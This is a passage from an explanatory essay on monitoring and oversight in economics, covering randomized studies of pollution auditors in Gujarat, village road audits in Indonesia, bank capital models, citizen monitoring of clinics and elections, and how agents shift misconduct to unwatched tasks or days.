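An agency that lacks expertise can hire experts or require the firms it regulates to hire them. The Indian state of Gujarat has taken the second approach since 1996. Its most heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and send a report to the state's pollution board. Each factory chooses its auditor and pays for the audit.

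The rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike them off for false reports. But some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements, because factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when taking and analysing the samples for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000.

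Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the board's help. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
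- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also commissioned back-checks at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit, and only 19% of readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

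Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of their particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. A lack of skill in measuring pollution therefore doesn't explain the false reports under the old rules, and more training would have achieved little. The board had obtained technical expertise, but it had left the auditors dependent on the factories for their income.

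About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This matches how the board punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of its responses to readings over 10 times the limit. More truthful reports gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on them.

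Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Randomly assigned auditors couldn't have afforded the measurements without a proper fee, and if the fee had been raised without back-checks, they could easily have kept the money and skipped the work. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

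### What it takes to stop a bribe

Jean Tirole analysed the general problem in 1986, using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor may find evidence about the agent and can report or hide it. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal therefore has to reward the supervisor for reporting it by at least as much as the agent would offer for silence, on top of the cost of hiring a supervisor who understands the work.

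In Gujarat, an audit team could handle at most 15 plants a year. With a fee of 45,000 rupees and costs of 40,000 per plant, a full year's work would earn it a profit of 75,000. Suppose a back-check always exposes a false report, and the punishment is to lose a year's work. With a 20% chance of a back-check, lying costs the team 15,000 rupees on average, so a factory can buy a favourable report by offering more than this. At the same 20% chance, a bribe of 50,000 rupees becomes unattractive only if the team stands to lose 250,000. The board could deter such a bribe by checking more often, banning dishonest auditors for longer, or paying auditors enough that they have more to lose.

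Random assignment helps because it stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor and gives the two little time to build trust. But back-checkers can take bribes too, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the reform might work less well over time if they began to collude with the auditors. Inspectors added to check the back-checkers could also be bribed. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat were somewhat protected from temptation because they audited a different class of factory and never competed for work from the plants they checked.

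Collusion explains much less about the other two cases. The Inspector General looked for improper ties to Madoff and found none that had affected the SEC's work. The German results don't show whether supervisors favoured the banks. Paying those inspectors more to resist bribes might have made no difference.

### Rules that are easier to enforce

If inspectors can't verify a complicated account, the rule could require a simpler one. Behn and colleagues cite Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001), who argue that coarse rules can work better than sophisticated ones when enforcement is difficult. To enforce a flat charge of €8 per €100 of company loans, a supervisor only has to check how much the bank has lent.

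The table of German loans shows the drawback of this simplicity. If the capital implied by actual defaults is taken as the right amount, a flat €8 is €1.90 too high for the safest-looking quarter of loans and €6.30 too low for the riskiest. The banks' models were €4.20 too low for the safest-looking quarter and €0.80 too low for the riskiest. The flat charge is closer to the right amount in every quarter except the riskiest, where the models are much closer.

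That comparison holds the loans fixed, but a flat charge would give banks a reason to make more of the riskiest loans, where the charge is furthest below what it should be. This was the complaint about Basel I that led to the use of models. Behn and colleagues still favour simpler and more transparent rules, but they don't try to weigh all the advantages and disadvantages, and they acknowledge that models may have improved the allocation of credit. They also found that the new system favoured large banks, because only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample took on the expense of running approved models. Those 45 increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest.

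A compromise is to keep the models but limit how far they can reduce required capital. The Basel III reforms of 2017 did this with two kinds of floor. One kind, the input floor, sets the lowest default probability a bank may use, which is 0.05% for companies. This would have made little difference to the German loans. In the group that looked safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, already above the floor, but the actual default rate was 0.53%.

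An output floor limits the total reduction in capital a bank can get from using models. When Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021, major jurisdictions still had to implement the reforms, and banks were lobbying against them. The European Union has since made the floor law, phasing it in from January 2025. In 2026, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 55% of what the standard approach would produce, and this minimum is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.

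The final floor applies to a bank as a whole, so a bank can offset very low figures for some loans with higher ones for others. If the floor applied separately to the safest-looking group of German loans, it would raise their capital from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100, close to the €6.10 implied by actual defaults. Loans under the new system had an average risk weight of 49%, compared with about 62% for loans still under the standard approach. The ratio is about 80%, so a bank with these averages would stay above the floor without changing anything.

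A leverage ratio requirement is simpler still, since it sets a minimum ratio of capital to total assets regardless of how risky those assets are. Blum (2008), cited in Leitner and Yilmaz's paper on model-based regulation, found that such a minimum can usefully supplement risk-based requirements when a regulator has limited ability to audit or punish banks.

Supervisors could hire more inspectors instead of simplifying the rules. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that more staff, or even models written by the supervisors, would solve the problem. Once a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, the bank has a reason to look for borrowers whose risk the model understates.

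### Charging banks for losses they didn't predict

A supervisor who can't judge a bank's model in advance might wait to see how it performs. The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard has discussed this approach, in which the supervisor compares the bank's predictions with its later losses and penalises the bank if the losses are too high. The supervisor then doesn't need to understand the model, just as liability protects a client who can't judge a repair but can tell whether her car works.

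But evidence accumulates slowly for loans to safe companies. The supervisor with 500 borrowers and 20 years of data would face the same delay if she used defaults to impose penalties. Penalising banks after every bad year would punish many honest ones for bad luck. The method suits loans that default often, or large portfolios whose default probabilities are badly wrong. For example, 1,000 borrowers like those in the safest-looking German group would produce 0.6 defaults a year if the model were accurate, but about 5 at the actual default rate.

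A bank also has its largest unexpected losses when it can least afford a penalty, and a bank that has failed can't pay one at all. The managers who approved the model may have left years earlier with their bonuses. A regulator could hold back part of their pay until the loans mature, but would then need to show that the losses came from a biased model and not from a recession.

Supervisors could check more quickly by requiring banks to report the interest rates they charge. If a bank charges one company much more than another and reports the same default probability for both, it should be able to explain the difference. A bank could charge less to make its estimates look consistent, but it would then lose income on each loan it underpriced. Interest rates also reflect competition and collateral, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of misreporting.

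### When closer inspection produces less information

An expert can choose how much to find out, but all these remedies assume that the expert already has the knowledge and the inspector has to extract it. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) show that a regulator may do worse by insisting on seeing everything, even if looking costs nothing.

In their example, a bank owes its creditors 1 and has 1 in cash and some other assets. It can invest the cash in a project that returns either 2 or nothing. The project's chance of success and the value of the other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in. In some states, shareholders gain from a project that is bad overall, because the creditors bear part of the loss if it fails.

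| State | Project's overall value | Value to shareholders if the bank owes 1 | Value to shareholders if the bank owes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4, but if the bank owes 1, its shareholders want it to invest in states 2 and 4. Nobody knows the state at the start, and the regulator can learn it only through the bank. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether it is state 1.

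Suppose the regulator sees every model that the bank builds. If the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator permits the project only in state 4, and the shareholders' average gain is 0.15. If the bank builds only the crude model, the regulator permits the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project's average value across those states is slightly more than its cost. The shareholders' average gain is then 0.185, so the bank builds only the crude model. As a result, it unknowingly invests in state 3, where everyone would have been better off without the investment. The overall gain is 0.05.

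Suppose the regulator commits to looking only at the crude model. The bank can then build the detailed model for its own use without giving the regulator grounds to forbid the project in state 2. The bank still invests in state 2, against the regulator's wishes, but it avoids investing in state 3, and the overall gain rises to 0.10.

The conclusion changes if the bank owes only 0.8. Its shareholders then bear more of the losses, so they gain more from knowing the state. Under full inspection, the detailed model is worth 0.15 to them and the crude one 0.125, so the bank builds the detailed model even though the regulator will see it. The bank then invests only in state 4. The overall gain is 0.15, which is the best possible result, so the regulator should inspect everything.

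In the general version of the model, full inspection is best when the bank's private benefit from information is either very high or very low. When the benefit is very high, the bank will investigate even under full inspection. When it is very low, the regulator would have to give up nearly all inspection to encourage the bank to learn more, and would then see little of what the bank learned. Lighter inspection helps only when the benefit is between these extremes, and a regulator would find it hard to tell which case applies to a particular bank.

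The German evidence doesn't test this theory directly. German banks had to build models to qualify for the new system, and the interest rates they charged suggest they already knew more than they reported. Leitner and Yilmaz also find that banks produce more information when good public models exist. A bank gains less by staying ignorant if the regulator has another source, such as a public model of default risk that doesn't rely on the bank's own estimates.

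## What does monitoring achieve when the monitor cannot punish?

Bank supervisors and securities regulators have legal powers, even if they don't always know how to use them, but many monitors have none. Villagers can watch their headman build a road, and patients can see that a clinic opens late, but they can't fine or dismiss anyone. In theory, monitoring deters misconduct only if someone penalises what the monitor finds, so these monitors should achieve little on their own. Some of the best evidence on this comes from village roads in Indonesia.

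### Digging up the road

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. To receive each further instalment, the team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, out of about 2,500 adults, and most belonged to the village elite.

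The team could steal by agreeing on false receipts with a supplier, or by billing the project for work that villagers had done for free. To measure this, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every finished road and measure how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers in neighbouring villages and asked workers about their wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had really cost and compared this with the team's accounts. Since some sand always blows off the truck, he also built four short test roads, with no theft, to find out how much material normally disappears.

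On average, about 24% of reported spending was missing. That figure depends on how typical the four test roads were. Comparisons between villages depend on this less, because the same correction applies to all of them.

Before construction began, Olken randomly chose villages for three kinds of extra monitoring:

- In 283 villages, officials learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The usual chance was about 4%.
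- In 199 villages, his team sent out 300 or 500 written invitations before each meeting. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one, and the village head normally decides who gets one.
- In 202 villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. Villagers could put it in a sealed box, and a researcher read out a summary at the meeting.

He assigned the audits independently of the invitations and forms, so some villages had both.

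### A threat without prosecutions

In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 27.7% in villages that had not been promised one. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and the smallest estimate isn't statistically significant. Olken settles on about 8 points.

The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. Some villages had already been audited during construction, but their results were no better than those of villages still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit, rather than anything the auditors corrected, therefore seems to have reduced the theft.

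Yet officials had little reason to fear prison. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as an irregular ledger or a missing receipt. In one case, nobody could produce a receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Olken found very few cases, if any, with enough evidence to prosecute.

The auditors could tell which projects were badly run, even though they couldn't prove theft. When they rated a village's administration one standard deviation better, the engineers typically found 5.5 points less of its spending missing. This is somewhat reassuring, because many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

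The auditors had hardly any power over a village head, but their audits could still lead to penalties because they read their findings to voters at an open village meeting. Officials risked having to return money in public, losing future projects, or losing the next election. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. In an earlier version of the same paper, Olken (2005) found that audits were particularly effective if the last election result suggested a close race.

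An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken estimates a net benefit of around $250 after accounting for other costs and the longer life of a properly built road. Auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of this at a lower cost, but the experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

Auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but didn't check who got the jobs. About 30% of households had someone working on the road for pay. Compared with other villagers, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get this work when officials expected an audit. For relatives of the project's head, the increase was 14 points. Olken suggests that officials who could no longer steal as much gave jobs to their relatives instead, a less lucrative benefit that the auditors weren't checking.

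Two findings count against the more innocent explanation that a team under scrutiny hired people it could trust to work hard. The audits had no clear effect on hiring people with many social ties, whom the team should also have been able to trust, and relatives of village officials were more likely to have the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken treats this evidence as suggestive.

### Why villagers protected wages but not materials

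The invitations raised attendance at each meeting by about 15 people, nearly all from outside the elite. But whether the invitations came alone or with comment forms, missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

The effect on wages was much larger. Invitations without comment forms reduced missing spending on labour by 14 to 22 points, but had no effect on missing spending on materials. Since materials made up about 70% of spending on the road and unskilled labour only 20%, total missing spending barely changed.

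Villagers may be able to see wages but not materials, since nobody can judge by eye how many cubic metres of rock lie in a kilometre of road. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009) compared the engineers' measurements with a survey that asked villagers how likely they thought corruption in the project was. Villagers were more suspicious where the team had overstated prices, which anyone can compare with market prices, but hardly more suspicious where it had overstated quantities. Almost all the missing money was in the quantities, and the average mark-up on prices was about zero. Overall, residents of a village with 10% more missing spending than average were less than 1% more likely to suspect corruption.

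This helps to explain why the villagers didn't protect the materials, but not why they protected the wages, because their suspicions were essentially unrelated to missing wages too. Olken therefore thinks motive mattered more than visibility. The typical way to steal wages was to persuade people to work as volunteers and then bill the project for their pay. If this came out at a meeting, those workers could demand the money. By contrast, a thin layer of rock harms everyone in the village a little, and each villager can leave it to somebody else to complain.

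Invitations also had less effect on wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend the meetings. Olken calls this result speculative, because villages that hired outsiders may have differed in other ways. Motive and visibility may also have worked together. A volunteer may suspect nothing until he hears at the meeting that the accounts list wages for his work. He then needs no expertise to know they are wrong.

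The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren took them home, although not every estimate was statistically significant. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads seem to have given them to people likely to approve of the project, since these forms came back with better ratings even though more money was missing. Weak monitoring is easier to undermine if the people being watched can choose the monitors.

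### Do audits discourage villagers from watching?

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper with the same main title as his. They grouped all the invitations together, with or without comment forms, and looked separately at villages that were certain to be audited and villages that were not. The table shows the share of road spending that was missing.

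| | No certain audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| Invitations through neighbourhood heads | 30.5% | 18.2% |

Without an audit, invitations sent through schools reduced missing spending almost as much as an audit did. In villages that already expected an audit, they made no difference. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the audits crowded out the villagers' own efforts. In their model, a villager takes part in monitoring if:

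λ + Δφ · ξ ≥ c

Here c is what he loses by taking part, including any risk of retaliation, and λ is the satisfaction he gets from doing it. ξ is the benefit to him of a road without corruption, and Δφ is how much his taking part raises the chance of getting one. If c is 3, λ is 1 and ξ is 50, he takes part only if he can raise that chance by at least 4 percentage points. If he expects the auditors to stop the theft anyway, he will probably stay at home.

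Evidence from the meetings gives this some support. Invitations brought in about 13 more people from outside the elite in villages without an audit and 10.5 more in audited villages, but this difference isn't statistically significant. In villages without an audit, invitations also led villagers to raise more problems and made serious action, such as replacing a supplier, more likely. Neither increased in audited villages, and both of these differences are statistically significant.

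However, less money was missing in the audited villages, so the villagers there had less to complain about and may have been just as vigilant. Auditors and villagers may also have deterred the same thefts, in which case adding a second monitor would achieve little even if nobody lost interest.

The samples are also small. Each cell of the table contains roughly 80 villages, and the 9-point fall from invitations through schools has a margin of error of about 10 points. In the main analysis, the difference between the effects with and without an audit is significant only at the 10% level, and in two alternative versions it isn't significant at all. The table also groups invitations with and without comment forms. Olken found that invitations sent through schools without the forms changed missing road spending by only about 1 point, so the forms may account for most of the fall.

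Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista published the reanalysis five years later in *Economic Development and Cultural Change* (2025). The published version reports that villagers' monitoring has a more than 90% smaller effect where there is also an audit. This is still the same experiment, so crowding out remains a plausible hypothesis that needs a larger test.

The working paper also estimates that inviting villagers brings a net benefit of $714 per village, nearly three times that of an audit. But the $714 figure counts only the villagers' time as a cost, not the printing, the distribution, or the staff who collected the comments and read them out.

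### Patients who watch their clinic

A better-known experiment had suggested that people with no formal power could achieve a great deal. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied 50 rural clinics in Uganda. In half the areas, local organisations gave residents a report on their clinic's performance and held meetings at which residents and staff agreed on improvements. A year later, more people were using these clinics, and the death rate of children under five was about a third lower than in the other areas. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that staff had changed their behaviour and more people had used the clinics, but they qualified some of the other results.

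*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a much larger trial, covering 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households between 2014 and 2017. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their experiments, the trial had four groups. The first received the full programme, which followed the original as closely as possible. The second received the information and help in drawing up plans, the third had only the meetings between residents and staff, and the fourth received nothing.

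Raffler and colleagues found modest improvements in how staff behaved, but no effect on how many people used the centres or on people's health. An earlier version, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), reports that patients were also slightly more satisfied. The programme was supposed to work by getting residents to put pressure on staff, but this didn't happen. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that took part in the trial, concludes in its summary that information and more oversight can slightly change what staff do. Staff may have improved because they felt watched, even though residents weren't watching them more closely.

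The larger trial is the better guide to the likely effect of such a programme. It had more than seven times as many clinics, and a small trial that finds a huge effect on something as rare as a child's death is quite likely to have overestimated it. The original result may still have been right for its time, because the trials took place about ten years apart and Ugandan health care may have changed.

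The information may matter more than the meetings. In an experiment that Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson published in 2017, organisers encouraged residents to monitor other Ugandan clinics but did not tell them how the clinics were performing. The encouragement alone had no effect on care or health. Like the Indonesian villagers with the materials, these residents had a reason to care about the result but no good way to judge it.

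### Observers who can only write a report

Election observers have even less formal power than villagers, who can at least vote. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, studied foreign observers at Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The organisers assigned each team polling stations without considering how people there were likely to vote, so the assignment was close to random. Observers stayed briefly at each station and could not stop the voting or throw out a ballot.

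At polling stations that observers visited, the incumbent's vote share was about 6 percentage points lower in the first round and about 2 points lower in the second. Hyde attributes the gap to observers deterring fraud. The effect may have forced the second round, since the incumbent fell just short of the 50% he needed to avoid it. But if his supporters moved some of their fraud to stations without observers, the gap overstates how much fraud the observers prevented.

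The observers' reports could still hurt a government that wanted foreign approval. Audits of applications for long-term care in the Netherlands lacked even this kind of threat. A public agency there decides who is entitled to care. Because people may need care quickly, the agency let providers submit applications for their clients and audited some of the applications afterwards. In *Audit Rates and Compliance*, Lindeboom, van der Klaauw and Vriend (2016) randomly varied how often the agency audited each provider. For some providers, they also made the audit rate depend on how well previous applications had done in audits.

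Neither change had a significant effect on the number or quality of applications. Lindeboom and colleagues prefer the explanation that providers faced no direct sanction for submitting a bad one. But monitoring that doesn't deter anyone can still help an overseer decide whom to monitor. Where the audit rate depended on past results, the rates for different providers diverged, which showed the agency whose applications it could trust.

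### Patrols and alarms

The auditors in Indonesia and the observers in Armenia had an effect partly because other people could act on their reports. This is escalation, and some systems of oversight rely on it almost entirely. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. Congress can act like a police patrol, checking a sample of what agencies do for violations. Or it can set up fire alarms, meaning rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the courts or Congress.

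McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, in reply to scholars who had accused it of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. Much of a patrol's time goes to conduct that nobody objects to, and violations outside its sample are missed. With alarms, the people who are harmed do most of the looking, and politicians get credit for helping them.

An alarm can be useful even if the person who raises it is often wrong. Suppose that officials steal heavily in 300 of 1,000 villages, and the government can afford to audit 40. If it picks villages at random, it will reach about 12 of the 300. Now suppose that villagers complain in 40% of the villages with heavy theft and 20% of the others. Complaints then come from 260 villages, 120 of which have heavy theft. If the government picks its 40 villages at random from these 260, it will reach about 18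 with heavy theft, or about 50% more for the same money.

Alarms work only for misconduct that somebody notices and has a reason to report. The Javanese villagers would have been a fairly good alarm for stolen wages but a poor one for missing rock. If audits happen only after complaints, officials who know that villagers can't detect a particular kind of theft can commit it without risking an audit. This is a reason to keep some random patrols, especially for harm that is spread thinly over many people.

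### Getting someone to answer

A complaint achieves little if it doesn't reach anyone with the power to act. Buntaine and Daniels (2020), in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, suggest this may be why citizen monitoring often fails, since reports get stuck too low in the bureaucracy. But reaching a powerful body isn't always enough, as the complaints to the SEC about Madoff showed.

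Serra, in *Combining Top-down and Bottom-up Accountability*, tested escalation in a laboratory game in which participants playing public officials could demand bribes. Under one set of rules the officials faced conventional audits, and under another, citizens could report them to a higher authority. Combining citizens' reports with official punishment reduced bribery, even though a report rarely led to punishment. However, the players did not have to go on living near the people they reported, as a villager who reports the headman does.

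Olken made the comment forms anonymous because villagers feared retaliation. He expected the forms to bring hidden problems to light, but villagers who received them were no more likely to discuss corruption at a meeting than villagers who received only invitations. The forms did raise the chance of serious action at a meeting by about 1.5 percentage points, from a very low level. Olken suggests that somebody with less to fear, perhaps a member of the elite, usually raised the problem, and that the forms showed everyone else how many of their neighbours agreed. Wide agreement would make it safer to side with that person, who would then seem likely to win.

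Anonymity may not protect a monitor if nobody else could have known about the misconduct. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2018). If an authority investigates only after a complaint, an official under investigation can infer that somebody complained, so he can keep the likely informant quiet by credibly threatening in advance to punish her. An absence of complaints may therefore mean either that there is no misconduct or that potential informants are afraid.

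Their remedy is for the authority to make its response less informative. Suppose that only one bookkeeper could expose the theft, and the headman thinks there is a 20% chance that she will. If auditors come only after a complaint, their arrival proves that she talked. If they also visit 30% of the villages where nobody has complained, he can be only about 45% sure that she did. If they visit just 60% of the villages with a complaint, and still 30% of the others, he can be only about 33% sure.

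The drawback is that the authority ignores some genuine complaints and uses some of its audits on villages where nobody has reported anything. But those audits can also find missing rock that no villager could notice.

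## How do agents change their behaviour when they know what is watched?

On Java, officials who expected an audit stole less from the road budget but gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors weren't checking for. Economists call it displacement when misconduct moves to a time, place or form that nobody is watching. If enough misconduct moves, everything an overseer measures can steadily improve while the work as a whole gets no better.

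### Rewarding only what the principal can measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, not all of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and writing, which standardised tests don't measure.

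Suppose a doctor works ten hours a day. Her clinic can count the hours she spends with patients, but it can't judge how well she uses the rest of the day to study their test results. Without a bonus, she spends three hours with patients and seven on test results. For each €1 of bonus the clinic pays per hour with patients, she moves one hour from test results to patients. Each task is useless without the other, so the value of her day is the hours she spends with patients multiplied by the hours she spends on test results.

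| Bonus per hour with patients | Hours with patients | Hours on test results | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| €2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| €4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| €6 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| €7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but any bonus above €2 makes the clinic worse off, even before counting the cost of the bonus. A manager who looked only at hours with patients would conclude that a €7 bonus worked best.

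In the general model, agents can also work more or less in total. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best reward for each unit of measured work is:

a = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, is worth to the principal. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of effort rises as he does more of each task. Nobody pays him for unmeasured work, so he does it only until another unit would be a burden. One more unit of measured work tires him, so he cuts unmeasured work by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

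If a unit of measured work is worth 10, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 8, and the measure is perfect, the best reward per unit of measured work is 10 when the two kinds of work don't compete. The best reward falls to 6 if each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, and it is negative if each unit displaces more than 1.25 units.

The strongest result is for an agent who will willingly work up to some limit and doesn't mind how he divides his time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Any reward for the measured task, however small, draws all his effort into it, and any penalty drives all his effort out of it. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is best, even if the measure is perfect and the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmström had earlier proved that any informative signal about an agent's effort is worth using, but his theorem was about a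 single kind of effort, and with two kinds the principal may do better to ignore an accurate measure.

A fixed wage works here only because the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus. If he isn't, the principal gets nothing. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. The clinic could pay one doctor for hours with patients and give a colleague a salary to study the test results.

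The same reasoning applies to penalties. Suppose an agent can gain 10 from one form of cheating, or 8 from another that the monitor can't detect. A monitor that completely deters the first form reduces the agent's gain by only 2.

### Cleaner air on one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air, and areas that exceed the limits face expensive controls on local industry. By a 1993 estimate, a monitoring site costs about $41,000 a year to run if it samples daily and $21,000 if it samples every sixth day. The EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the sampling dates in advance.

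Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study air quality on the five days in every six when pollution was not monitored. At about 10:30 each morning, a NASA satellite measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. Around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones.

Zou found no such gap near sites that took samples every day, or near more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants on the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap disappeared afterwards. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of these results.

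The average gap is small because most places had little reason to hide pollution most of the time. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's particle level had been above the annual limit, and close to zero after clean months.

When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on its former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so polluters don't seem to have been moving their pollution from monitored days to unmonitored ones. The monitors made the air cleaner, but only on the days they ran, and the EPA treated those days as typical. With a gap of 7% between monitored and unmonitored days, an average based on the monitored days alone would be about 5.5% too low.

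Factories had a motive to hide pollution, but Zou doubts that they could have coordinated to do so by themselves. The EPA penalises whole areas, and local governments can forecast high-pollution days and issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In 346 reporting areas, these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on monitoring days. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which typically run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily shift production by a day.

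Monitoring more often may help, but the evidence conflicts. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, at sites that took a sample every third day. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports a gap of about 9% at such sites between 2014 and 2020, and an inconclusive result for the six-day schedule. The evaluation covered different years and used a more detailed estimate of pollution, which may explain some of the disagreement. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses, which it didn't share, didn't support the findings.

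The Inspector General also found about 4% more pollution when monitors that should run daily were off. Local agencies might schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, though monitors may also fail more often in heat or smoke. The Inspector General didn't accuse any particular site of cheating.

### Doctors with an observer in the room

In 2006, Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu reported how the quality of doctors' care changed when their research team sat in on consultations in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They asked patients what the doctor had done, including patients seen before the team arrived. By the patients' accounts, the quality of care was steady until the observers arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when they did, and then declined to about its earlier level between the tenth and fifteenth consultations.

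The doctors gave better care as soon as the observers arrived, so they must already have known how. Giving them a reason to use their training would probably have achieved more than training them further. The decline resembles the one in the laboratory game with an unknown review rate, where physicians behaved well until they discovered how rare reviews were. The observers in Tanzania imposed no penalties, and the doctors may have got used to them.

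An inspector who stays for five consultations will therefore see a doctor's best work. She will learn what he is capable of, but little about how he treats patients on an ordinary day.

### Moving down the road

Before Ghana's 2008 election, the Electoral Commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some people had re-registered by mistake after losing their cards, but the main parties also accused each other of bringing in supporters to register illegally. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln (2012) tested whether observers would stop illegal registration or move it elsewhere.

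The researchers randomly chose 13 constituencies to have observers and 26 to have none. Within the 13, they sent observers to a random quarter of the electoral areas, the small districts in which people register. The experiment covered 868 areas in all. The observers, who couldn't interfere, arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit and up to a full day on later visits.

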